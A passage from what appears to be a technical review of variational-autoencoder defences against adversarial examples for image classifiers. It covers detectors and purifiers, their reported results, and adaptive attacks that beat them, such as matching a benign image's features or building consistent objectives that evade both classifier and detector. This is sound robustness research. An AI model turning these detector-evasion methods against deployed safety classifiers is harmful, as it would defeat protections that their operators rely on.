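Ghosh and colleagues train a single VAE for all classes. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians with one component per class. Each component is centred on a point with a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else. The later cluster-separation detector uses similar centres.

In an ordinary VAE, the encoder chooses how much noise to add to each code. Here the amount is fixed, which simplifies the ELBO. The KL term splits into two parts,

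$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(z)\big]-H\big(q(z|x)\big),$$

where the entropy H measures how widely the encoder spreads its codes. With fixed noise the entropy is constant, so training can ignore it. If the image and its label are also independent given the code, the ELBO for an image with label y becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x|z)+\log p(y|z)+\log p(z)\big]+\text{constant}\\
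&\quad=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x|z)+\log p(z|y)\big]+\text{constant}.
\end{aligned}$$

The lower line follows from Bayes' rule when all classes are equally common. Both remaining distributions are Gaussian, so the loss is a sum of two squared distances:

$$\|x-g(f(x)+\eta)\|^2+\alpha\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2.$$

Here f(x) is the encoder's mean, g is the decoder, η is the fixed noise, μ_y is the centre of class y, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

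At test time, the system assigns an image x to the class whose centre is nearest to f(x). It rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold τ_enc, or if the reconstruction error exceeds another threshold τ_dec. On MNIST, the codes have ten dimensions and the noise has a variance of 1/3000 in each. If the clusters also have this variance, τ_enc accepts codes up to about 0.09 from a centre, while any two centres are 1.41 apart.

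Even if an attacker hits such a small target, the reconstruction error can expose the attack. If a perturbed 7 lands in the cluster for 3s, the decoder draws a 3, which does not match the 7, so the error is high. The attacker can avoid this if the latent space has a hole, meaning a code near the centre for 3s that decodes to something else. Noise during training should leave few holes, because it trains the decoder on many codes around each centre. When Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder set its own noise, the reconstructions became blurrier, they had to raise the threshold, and the system caught far fewer FGSM images.

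The conflict protects an image only against small perturbations. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the closest drawing that the decoder can produce from the accepted part of a wrong cluster. An attacked image must lie within τ_dec of such a drawing, so by the triangle inequality the attacker needs

$$\|\delta\|_2\ge d-\tau_{\text{dec}}.$$

On MNIST, the median distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label is below 9, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 8.4. If the decoder's outputs are about as close to each other as real digits are, the guarantee no longer holds for a typical image once the reconstruction threshold reaches only 0.6. An ℓ2 budget of 2.0 allows a much larger threshold.

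### No successes in 9,000 attacks

Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and COIL-100 (photographs of 100 objects). The table shows the system's results on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| SVHN | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
| COIL-100 | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

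The system can also try to classify the images it rejects. It searches for the latent code whose reconstruction is closest to the image, starting from each class centre in turn, and picks the class whose centre is nearest to that code. This is similar to the ABS decision rule, and it recovered the right label for 110 of the 181 rejected MNIST images.

Under FGSM attacks on the MNIST encoder, the share of accepted errors never exceeded 3.89%. On all three datasets, the system rejected every image that PGD and MIM produced with their default settings. None of these attacks took the decoder into account, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a serious test would require an attack on the encoder, the decoder and both thresholds.

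Their own version of such an attack aims for a target class t and minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau_{\text{dec}}}\|x+\delta-g(f(x+\delta))\|^2\Big)^a+\|\delta\|^2\\
&\quad+\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau_{\text{enc}}}(\mu_t-f(x+\delta))^{\top}\Sigma_t\,(\mu_t-f(x+\delta))\Big)^b,
\end{aligned}$$

where Σ_t is the covariance of the target cluster, and the exponents a and b, both above 1, make the cost rise steeply beyond each threshold. They took 100 random images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and SVHN and attacked each image once for every wrong class, which makes 9,000 attacks per dataset. Every attacked image was either correctly classified or rejected.

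The SVHN result is suspiciously good. The system accepts a wrong label for 4.58% of unaltered SVHN images, so about 46 of the 1,000 sampled images should have been accepted with wrong labels even before the attack. Unless Ghosh and colleagues left those images out, their attack produced fewer accepted errors than would be expected with no attack.

The printed objective also multiplies by the covariance, whereas a distance measured in units of the cluster's spread should divide by it. This may only be a misprint. With a variance of 1/3000, the printed term for the target cluster would be below 0.01 even at the centre of the original class, so it would push the code towards the target only very weakly. With division, the term would start at about 220 before the exponent is applied, and the push would be strong.

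A related experiment suggests that gradient descent can satisfy both thresholds. Ghosh and colleagues started from random noise and used the same objective without the penalty on the size of the perturbation. The system rejected most of the results, but the few it accepted looked like real members of the target class. The published white-box tests set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so they don't show whether an attacker could satisfy both thresholds within a given limit.

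### The retest of the Gaussian mixture VAE

Joe and colleagues used this defence as a baseline in their 2020 tests. To the ordinary classification objective they added a single evasion score,

$$q(x)=\|f(x)-\mu_{\hat y}\|_2+\|x-g(f(x))\|_2,$$

and optimised the result with the same 1,000-step PGD attacks as for their own detector. The table gives the ASR-1 for each budget.

| Dataset and budget | Targeted | Untargeted |
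|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ = 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 = 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 = 15 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| MNIST, ℓ0 = 25 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ = 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR10, ℓ2 = 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the defence was no better than an undefended classifier, which had an untargeted ASR-1 of 0.86. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, it reduced the ASR-1 from 0.75 to 0.27. The triangle inequality suggests this pattern, because reconstruction error limits an image's ℓ2 distance from the decoder's outputs but does little to limit many small changes spread over all the pixels. The averaged AUC at ℓ∞ = 0.3 was still 0.94, so a high AUC again accompanied a high success ratio.

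The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients either. NES, a black-box attack, had an ASR-1 of 0.54 on MNIST at the same budget. Transferred attacks reached only 0.08, which fits the original finding that attacks designed without considering the decoder rarely succeed.

On CIFAR10, the average AUC under untargeted ℓ∞ attacks was 0.00, so the detector rated nearly every attacked image less suspicious than nearly every benign one. This is probably because a small VAE reproduces photographs badly, which gives benign images large reconstruction errors. An attacker can lower the error by removing detail that the decoder cannot reproduce.

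Joe and colleagues got these numbers from a reimplementation they wrote from the published description to compare with their own detector. It correctly classified 99% of clean MNIST images but only 61% of clean CIFAR10 images. Ghosh and colleagues never tested their method on CIFAR10, and a model this inaccurate represents it poorly. ASR-1 counts only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so errors on clean images do not directly inflate the ratio, but a network that separates the classes badly is probably easier to attack even on the images it gets right.

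The reimplementation may also have been more lenient. Joe and colleagues describe the detection score as the sum of the latent distance and the reconstruction error, whereas the original applies a separate threshold to each. Suppose the limits are 0.09 for the latent distance and 5 for the reconstruction error. An image whose code is 0.6 from its centre fails the original test, but if its reconstruction error is 4.4, the sum is 5.0, which passes a combined limit of 5.09. The original system also rejected 1.81% of benign MNIST images, compared with 1% for the reimplementation. The CIFAR10 result is therefore weak evidence about the original method. On MNIST, where the reimplementation is accurate, these differences seem too small to explain why no targeted attack succeeded in one test and 72% did in the other.

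### The same two signals in a newer detector

Reconstruction error and latent position remain popular signals. Yousefi and Debroy (2026) apply them in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* to systems where a camera or other small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server. A VAE trained on benign features flags those with unusual reconstruction error and latent shift.

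On features from an image classifier for CIFAR-100, a basic version of this detector caught 94.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of benign messages. Impulsive transmission noise raised the false positive rate to 30%, although the classifier itself lost only 0.57 percentage points of accuracy under severe noise. Yousefi and Debroy therefore give the detector an extra feature that describes the noise, and report AUCs of up to 0.90.

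Their threat model assumes a black-box attack in which a separate VAE generates features that make the server as confident as possible in a wrong label. The attacker does not try to lower the detector's scores, so success against this attack is no evidence that the detector would stop an adaptive attacker. Anyone who can rewrite the transmitted features could easily send the features of a real photograph of another class, and a detector that sees only the features would accept them as often as it accepts any benign message.

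### GBZ: one code for the image and the label

Li and colleagues compared seven VAE-based classifiers that connect the image x, the label y and the code z in different ways. The most robust was GBZ, which factorises their joint distribution as

$$p(x,z,y)=p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z).$$

GBZ samples a code from the prior, then uses a label decoder to predict the label y from the code and an image decoder to sample the image x from it. As in the Gaussian mixture VAE, the image and the label are independent given the code, but GBZ learns its label decoder instead of fixing a cluster for each class.

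The encoder q(z|x,y) takes a candidate label as well as the image. To score class c, the system draws K codes from the encoder for that class and computes

$$s_c(x)=\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(z_k)\,p(y_c|z_k)\,p(x|z_k)}{q(z_k|x,y_c)}.$$

This is importance sampling. Almost all codes drawn from the prior would decode to some other image, so the codes are drawn from the encoder's distribution q, where they are more likely to decode to the input. Dividing by q corrects for this bias. As K grows, the score approaches log p(x, y_c), which is needed for Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues use K = 10, which takes far less computation than the 8,000 random codes per class in ABS but gives a noisier score.

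Suppose K = 2 and the logarithms of the two ratios are −100 and −103 for class 3, and both −101 for class 8. Class 3 then scores −100.6 and class 8 scores −101.0, so the image is labelled 3. If a new draw for class 3 gives −102 and −103, its score falls to −102.4 and the same image is labelled 8.

Li and colleagues add three ways to reject an image. Marginal detection rejects it if p(x) is too low, and logit detection rejects it if p(x, y) is too low for the predicted label. KL detection compares the image's vector of class probabilities with the average vector for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the image if the divergence is large. The thresholds allow 5% false positives on the training data.

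Photographs were difficult, as usual, and two models closely related to GBZ classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR10 images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore tested the full method on only two CIFAR10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs. For all ten classes, they replaced the VAE's pixel input with features from the middle of VGG16, an ordinary pretrained classifier, which brought clean accuracy to about 90%.

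### What the designers' joint attack found

On MNIST, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, GBZ kept 31% accuracy under PGD but only 5% under MIM. MIM is similar to PGD with momentum added, so PGD was probably getting stuck. Li and colleagues tested for gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients) using transferred attacks and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's scores. They found that these attacks were all weaker than PGD and concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. But SPSA's failure is weak evidence against masking, because class scores that change from one draw to the next also disturb numerical gradient estimates.

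They also attacked the classifier and the detector together. For a true label y, their PGD attack minimised

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(y|x+\delta)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;\Phi(x+\delta)-\tau\big),$$

where p_k is the class probability from the k-th set of codes, Φ is the detection score and τ is its threshold. The weight λ sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. The table gives their results for GBZ with logit detection on MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The last column is calculated from the other two, treating the detection rate as a share of the misclassified images.

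| λ | Accuracy | Detection rate | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues observed that accuracy rises as detection falls, and inferred that an attacker cannot beat both parts at once. The last column does not support this, because raising λ from 0 to 1 almost quadruples the share of images that are both misclassified and accepted, which is what an attacker wants. An attacker who tried every λ on each image would do at least as well. On aeroplanes and frogs, at a budget of 0.1, accuracy was about 60% and the detection rate about 6%, so more than a third of the images were both misclassified and accepted.

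### The simpler attack

Tramèr and colleagues retested GBZ in 2020 using the released code and models, so their results do not depend on a reimplementation. They already had reason to doubt the original evaluation, because its attacks failed to reduce accuracy to zero even at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on MNIST.

One early experiment added random noise to each image several thousand times, and MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. Errors occurred even without the noise, because the class scores varied so much between draws of the latent codes that the model misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit an image with a 5% chance of misclassification 14 times and have a better than even chance of at least one error. Drawing more codes would fix this but make the classifier slower.

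Tramèr and colleagues then looked at the parts of the class score. For each code, its logarithm is

$$\log p(x|z)+\log p(y_c|z)+\log p(z)-\log q(z|x,y_c).$$

Only the label term log p(y_c|z) differed much between classes. This may be because all classes in GBZ share one image decoder and one prior, so the encoder for a wrong class can propose codes that reconstruct the image just as well, leaving only the label decoder to distinguish the classes. ABS has a separate decoder for each class and chooses the label based on reconstruction. Although GBZ has the form of a generative classifier, in practice it relies largely on ordinary prediction of the label from the code.

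Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to lower the label term for the true class, ignoring the other three terms. To deal with the randomness, they averaged over 100 codes while constructing the attack, then tested the images on the usual version with 10 codes. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, and CIFAR10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

KL detection caught only 20% of these MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR10 ones, although the attack had not targeted it. Minimising the KL divergence directly was slow and did not work. Copying the internal state of a benign image did. On CIFAR10, Tramèr and colleagues chose a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

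$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\|^2,$$

where φ is the VGG16 feature extractor in front of the VAE. Once the features match, everything computed from them matches too, including the label and the detection score. The attack succeeded every time, leaving the combined classifier and detector with no robust accuracy. The VAE could not help, because an undefended network had already turned the attacked image into a convincing member of another class.

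On MNIST, each attacked image had a 90% chance of fooling the combined system. The other 10% may come from the model's own randomness, since it is about as unreliable on clean images. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which did not change clean accuracy, PGD on the label term succeeded on every image. They stopped the search as soon as the current image also passed the detector.

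### Attacking a defence with several loss terms

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented GBZ and the other twelve defences in their study without new attack techniques. Their attacks were always simpler than the original ones, and they added a term to the objective only when a simpler one had failed. They warn that no single method would have worked on all thirteen defences.

To simplify an attack on a VAE defence, an attacker first separates the training loss from the decision at test time. The training loss may have reconstruction, KL and penalty terms, but the attacker has to deal only with the quantities that determine the label and whether the defence rejects the input.

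| Defence | Label depends on | Rejection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two-latent-space detector | Length of the robust code in each VAE | Length of the vulnerable code in the predicted class's VAE |
| Gaussian mixture VAE | Distance to each centre | Distance to the nearest centre; reconstruction error |
| GBZ | Mostly the label decoder | Class probabilities, with KL detection |

An attack on the two-latent-space detector can therefore leave out every term of the detector's training loss, but an attack on the Gaussian mixture VAE has to keep the reconstruction error because that system compares the reconstruction with the input.

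The remaining terms must add up to a consistent objective, meaning that better values always indicate a more successful attack. Li and colleagues' joint objective is inconsistent. With λ = 1, an image with a log-probability of −20 for the true label and a detection score 8 above the threshold has a total of −12. An image with a log-probability of −2 that passes the detector has a total of −2. Because the attack minimises the total, the image that the detector rejects counts as the better result. Tramèr and colleagues had found a different inconsistency in Yin and colleagues' attack on their own one-detector-per-class defence.

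One remedy is to stop rewarding each term once it has done its job. For the two-latent-space detector, let r_c be the length of the robust code in the VAE for class c, v_t the length of the vulnerable code in the VAE for the target class t, and ρ_t the shortest vulnerable code that the detector accepts. The attacker can minimise

$$\max\Big(0,\;\kappa+r_t-\min_{c\neq t}r_c\Big)+\max\big(0,\;\rho_t-v_t\big).$$

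This loss is zero exactly when the target class t leads by the margin κ and the detector accepts the image, whatever weight the attacker gives each part. Running the attack once for each wrong class, with the encoder's means as the latent codes, would also avoid a changing target and random sampling.

If the two parts conflict, the attacker can instead try to match all the codes of a real image from class t. Tramèr and colleagues used this strategy on a detector by Roth and colleagues that checks how a classifier's raw scores respond to noise. Its designers claimed that it caught 71% of attacks, but it caught none after Tramèr's team matched the raw scores of a benign image and averaged over the noise. Matching is harder against adversarially trained networks such as the two-latent-space detector. Matching the code is also not enough to fool the Gaussian mixture VAE, because an attacked 7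 with the code of a real 3 still has to resemble the decoder's image of a 3.

An attack's success depends on the form of each term in its objective as well as on which terms it includes. Pang and colleagues built a classifier that, like the Gaussian mixture VAE, picks the nearest of several fixed centres. Attacks using the usual softmax loss reduced its accuracy on CIFAR10 to 24%, but attacks that directly minimised the distance to each wrong centre reduced it to below 0.5%. Another defence combined many small classifiers through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that removed the unnecessary steps, used a better-behaved loss and tried every wrong class reduced that defence's accuracy from 57% to below 5%. For the two-latent-space detector, the lengths in the objective above likewise avoid the vanishing gradient of l_pass.

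Training on a weak attack can also make a defence less robust. One of the thirteen defences used a discontinuous activation function that kept PGD from finding useful gradients. Its adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR10, but an attack that averaged gradients over many nearby points reduced this to 0.16%, so it was much less robust than adversarial training alone. The two-latent-space detector also trains on attacks that use l_pass, so a better objective would have to replace l_pass in its training loop as well as in the final test.

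## Variational autoencoders that remove or split off the perturbation

The two-latent-space and cluster-separation detectors are meant to give adversarial inputs different latent codes from clean ones, whereas purification is meant to give them similar codes. The encoder should map an attacked image of a 7 to the same kind of code as a clean 7, so that the decoder produces a clean 7 that an ordinary classifier can label. Because such a system never rejects an input, it has to recover the right label even when the input is adversarial.

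The VAE purifier turns an input x into an image G(x), which the classifier f then labels, so the system's output is f(G(x)). Many papers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the parameters of f, even if the attack ignores G. An attack that ignores G can make the purifier look much more robust than it is.

To see why, let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss and J the matrix of derivatives of G, which describes how the reconstruction changes with the input. A small perturbation δ raises the loss of the defended system by about gᵀJδ. Suppose an image has two pixels, g = (3, 1), and the VAE erases any change to the left pixel but passes on any change to the right one. Without the VAE, the best perturbation of ℓ2 length ε points along g and raises the loss by 3.16ε. With the VAE, the same perturbation raises the loss by only 0.32ε, because most of it falls on the left pixel. An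 attacker who knows about the VAE changes only the right pixel and raises the loss by ε, so the real improvement is about threefold, rather than the tenfold suggested by the first attack.

### Three losses for an attacked image

An ordinary VAE trains on clean images by minimising the negative ELBO. To train on attacked images $\tilde x=x+\delta$, one could replace x with $\tilde x$ throughout. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, replaced it only in the encoder, so that the decoder still has to draw the clean image. The three losses are

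$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{clean}}&=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),\\
L_{\text{copy}}&=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x|z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),\\
L_{\text{purify}}&=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

With L_clean, the code keeps whatever helps reconstruct clean images. A short code has little room for fine noise, so the VAE may drop a perturbation by accident. However, an attacker can search for a perturbation that the VAE keeps.

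With L_copy, the code has to represent the perturbation as well as the digit. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, leaving the perturbation out of a reconstructed MNIST image can add up to 784 × 0.09 = 70.6 to the squared error, so training favours keeping it. The vulnerable head of the two-latent-space detector has a reconstruction term of this kind. That suits a detector, which needs the perturbation to identify adversarial inputs, but a purifier trained with this term would pass the perturbation on to the classifier.

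With L_purify, encoding information about the perturbation raises the KL term and is useful only if it helps to predict the clean image. Suppose three pixels have clean values (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and attacked values (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). If the decoder outputs the attacked values, the squared error is 0.27 under L_purify and 0 under L_copy. If it outputs the clean values, the error is 0 under L_purify and 0.27 under L_copy.

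L_purify also has an exact meaning in the latent space. The derivation of the ELBO works for any distribution over codes, including one that the encoder computes from a different image, so

$$\log p(x)=-L_{\text{purify}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

For a fixed decoder, the left-hand side does not depend on the encoder. Lowering the loss therefore moves the attacked image's codes towards p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced the clean image.

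The encoder can achieve this without ignoring the perturbation. An untargeted FGSM or PGD attack computes δ from the correct label, so δ contains information about the label, and the encoder may learn to use it. A VAE that did so would depend on patterns specific to particular attacks.

### Defense-VAE against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Li and Ji made twelve attacked versions of every training image, using FGSM, a variant of FGSM with a random first step, and CW, each at four settings. They trained the VAE on these and on the clean images. The simplest version of Defense-VAE leaves the classifier unchanged, while the strongest version trains the VAE and the classifier together by adding the classification loss to L_purify.

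The table gives accuracies averaged over the three attacks and several classifier architectures. Fashion MNIST is the full ten-class clothing dataset, and CelebA is a set of face photographs, which the classifiers sort by gender.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defense-VAE | Trained together | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 8% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Fashion MNIST | 85% | 10% | 79% | 86% | 83% |
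| CelebA | 95% | 5% | 92% | 94% | 87% |
| CIFAR10 | 79% | 5% | 44% | 50% | 41% |

Defense-VAE matches or beats Defense-GAN in most of these averages. It also runs about 50 times faster because it uses one pass through the encoder instead of Defense-GAN's long search. But Li and Ji use "white-box" in the narrow sense, and every attack in the table targets only the classifier.

Even among classifier-only attacks, the defence depends on which ones are in the training set. When Li and Ji left out CW, accuracy under CW on Fashion MNIST fell from 74–87%, depending on the classifier, to 31–44%. Adding DeepFool, an attack that leaves similar patterns, to the training set recovered most of the lost accuracy. The VAE had apparently learned to undo the kinds of perturbation it was trained on.

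Defense-VAE may also have used the perturbations as clues to the correct label. One unmodified classifier correctly labelled 71.6% of clean Fashion MNIST images, but 73.7% of the images Defense-VAE reconstructed from attacked ones. The VAE may have produced more typical-looking clothes than the originals, but label information leaked through the perturbations would also raise accuracy.

*Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same training scheme to protect a radio base station that must aim a narrow beam at a phone. Trying every beam takes too long, so a neural network predicts the best one from the signal strengths that the phone measures on a few wider beams. A jammer can alter those measurements slightly and make the network pick the wrong beam. A VAE trained on clean and attacked measurements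 reconstructs the clean ones before the network uses them.

In simulations the defended network kept 85% accuracy, 15 to 20% better than defensive distillation, an older defence that Carlini and Wagner had already broken in 2016. Khan and colleagues specify unusually clearly what the attacker knows. Their "semi-white box" attacker has every parameter of the beam classifier but is unaware of the VAE, while their black-box attacker has only a substitute classifier. They define a true white-box attacker, who would also know the VAE, only for contrast. The perturbation is a single step along the normalised gradient in both training and the attack model, so the 85% measures how well the VAE removes the kind of perturbation it was trained on when the attacker doesn't know about the VAE.

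In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) rebuilt Defense-VAE for MNIST and confirmed its high accuracy against attacks that target only the classifier. It scored 97% under PGD and 96% under MIM, neither of which they had used in training. They then ran a stronger attack, the Overpowered Attack by Jalal and colleagues, which looks for two codes whose decoded images lie close together but get different labels. Accuracy fell to 44%, or to 34% if a digit counts as correct only when the classifier is right at every noise setting of the attack. An ordinary VAE trained to copy its input scored 31% and 20%. By this measure, learning to remove perturbations improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

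Morlock and Wang tried to improve on Defense-VAE by adding two loss terms. One penalises the model when the classifier mislabels the redrawn image. The other pulls each code towards a centre for its class and away from the other centres, much as the cluster-separation detector does. Each term improved accuracy in all eleven classifier-only tests. Under the Overpowered Attack, however, the clustering term lowered accuracy by about one point and the classification term lowered it by six.

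Morlock and Wang object that the attack sometimes turns a digit into a different one, and show an example with an ℓ2 change of 3.8. The objection is reasonable at that distance, and it could explain the small differences between versions. It is much less likely to explain the fall from 97% to 44%, since nearly all the errors would have to be digits that had really changed class, and they did not count these. Their formula for the attack contains only the decoder and the classifier. Running PGD through the encoder as well would be straightforward, because all three are differentiable networks.

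### One reconstruction per class

PuVAE avoids attacks in training altogether. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, trained a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive a class label along with their usual input, on clean images only. The loss is a weighted sum,

$$0.01\,L_{\text{rec}}+0.1\,L_{\text{KL}}+10\,L_{\text{class}},$$

where L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_class is the loss of a separate, fixed classifier on the redrawn image. With so little weight on accurate reconstruction, the decoder draws a typical member of whichever class it is told to draw. Hwang and colleagues chose these weights because they gave the best defence. When they put more weight on reconstruction than on the KL term, the decoder produced strange images.

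At test time the label is unknown, so PuVAE redraws the input once for every class and keeps the version closest to the input. For an attacked image of a 7, the root-mean-square distance might be 0.21 to the version drawn as a 7, 0.24 to the version drawn as a 1 and 0.33 to the version drawn as a 3. PuVAE would then pass the redrawn 7 to the classifier.

This is nearly the decision rule of ABS, the classifier by Schott and colleagues that labels an image by the class whose VAE accounts for it best. PuVAE has in effect chosen a label before the classifier runs, and the classifier mostly confirms it. But ABS searches for the best code, while PuVAE uses whatever code its encoder produces. An attacker who knows about PuVAE can therefore manipulate the encoder's output so that the version of the image for some wrong class matches the input more closely than the version for the right class.

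Hwang and colleagues made their adversarial examples from the target classifier alone, and this shows in their results. On MNIST, one undefended classifier kept 12% accuracy under FGSM and none under the iterative form of the same attack. With PuVAE, accuracy was 81% under FGSM and 92% under the iterative attack, so the iterative attack now did less damage than FGSM. The same reversal appears for every classifier on all three datasets they tested. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign. The likely reason here is that the iterative attack tunes its perturbation finely to the classifier, and this tuning is lost when the VAE reconstructs the image, while FGSM's cruder change survives better.

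Even against these attacks, PuVAE kept 32% to 36% accuracy on CIFAR10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. Its main advantage over Defense-GAN was speed. It took 0.11 seconds to process 128 MNIST images, while Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds.

The more recent *Def-VAE* (Li, Wu and Yan, 2025) also trains a VAE only on clean images, and uses its latent codes both to flag adversarial inputs and to recover their original class. The abstract claims high success rates against diverse attacks for any classifier, but gives no rates and does not specify whether any attacker knew of the VAE.

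### Splitting the image instead of cleaning it

A purifier discards whatever it fails to redraw. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, keep it. Their CD-VAE splits an image into the reconstruction G(x) and the remainder R(x) = x − G(x), and trains a classifier D on the remainder. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\gamma\log D_y\big(x-G(x)\big),$$

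where D_y is the probability that D gives to the correct label, and β is 0.2. The reconstruction term rewards the VAE for leaving nothing over, and the last term rewards it for leaving whatever D needs to name the class. In a photograph of a dog, the remainder tends to keep sparse details such as the ears and the nose, while G(x) takes the lighting, the background and the general shape.

G(x) still contains information about the class. On CIFAR10 with γ = 2, a classifier trained and tested on G(x) alone reached 75% accuracy. The loss discourages the VAE from taking features that D needs, but it doesn't stop G(x) from containing other evidence of the class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues call G(x) class-redundant, and their defence relies on that evidence.

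Their argument starts from which part of an image an ordinary classifier relies on. On CIFAR10, a classifier trained on whole images was right on 93% of the remainders but only 19% of the reconstructions, so an attack on it should mostly damage the remainder. On a 203-class subset of ImageNet, such a classifier was right on only 11% of the remainders but 65% of the reconstructions. Even there, the measured perturbations fell mostly in the remainder. PGD changed the whole image by an ℓ2 distance of 39, the remainder by 41 and the reconstruction by 17.

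Much of this probably has little to do with classes. A VAE that blurs fine detail leaves most of any noisy perturbation in the remainder, regardless of what the classifier uses. For the defence on CIFAR10, Yang, Zhou and colleagues also set γ to 0.002, a thousandth of the value that best balanced reconstruction and classification. A comparison with γ = 0, an ordinary VAE, would show how much the splitting contributes.

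The two parts have different uses. For detection, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran three existing detectors on R(x) instead of x, and the detectors performed better in almost every test. One of them flags an image if few clean training images have similar internal features. Its AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.99 against PGD on CIFAR10, and from 0.70 to nearly 1.00 against FGSM on the ImageNet subset. These attacks took at most five steps and were optimised only to change a classifier's label, not to evade the detector. Athalye and colleagues had already evaded another of the three detectors, which uses local intrinsic dimensionality.

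For defence, they classify G(x). On CIFAR10, this kept 77% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 against attackers who have the ordinary classifier but not the VAE, a setting they call grey-box. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96% to 87%. Against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, accuracy was only 19%.

They acknowledge that the grey-box result cannot carry over to an attacker who knows the system, because such an attacker maximises the loss of the classifier that reads G(x + δ), and the perturbation then goes mainly into G. For this case they developed a form of adversarial training. If an attack makes the system mistake a cat for a dog, they train the classifier on G(x̃) to output "cat" and the classifier on R(x̃) to output "dog", while the VAE learns to reconstruct the attacked image itself, as in L_copy. This should move the misleading evidence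 into the remainder. The method resembles the two-latent-space detector, except that the two parts are images instead of codes.

The following are accuracies on CIFAR10 under attacks through both the VAE and the classifier. ReColor changes colours, and the JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format stores. PAT is perceptual adversarial training, a 2021 method that limits perturbations by how different the images look.

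| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | ReColor | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-VAE, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 81% | 41% | 43% | 62% | 73% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ PGD | 87% | 49% | 19% | 30% | 55% | 5% |
| PAT | 82% | 30% | 35% | 49% | 71% | 46% |

Yang, Zhou and colleagues emphasise the average over attacks not used in training, where CD-VAE leads PAT by 51% to 50%. CD-VAE does worse than plain adversarial training at the ℓ∞ budget it was trained for, but it resists a much wider range of other attacks. An attacker free to choose the method would use StAdv against CD-VAE and the ℓ∞ attack against PAT, and would succeed slightly more often against CD-VAE.

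### Optimising the ELBO at test time

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, also avoid adversarial training, but they repair the input instead of replacing it with a reconstruction. They train a VAE together with a classifier h that reads its code, maximising

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log h_y(z)\big],$$

with λ = 8. At test time the networks stay fixed and the input changes. Starting from a random correction c, the system repeats

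$$c\leftarrow\Pi\Big(c+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{c}\,\mathrm{ELBO}(\tilde x+c)\Big),$$

where Π keeps every pixel within a set distance of the input. This is PGD in the service of the defender, who looks for a nearby image that the VAE finds more probable. On CIFAR10 the correction may change each pixel by up to 8/255 over 32 steps. The system does this from 16 random starting points and classifies the best result.

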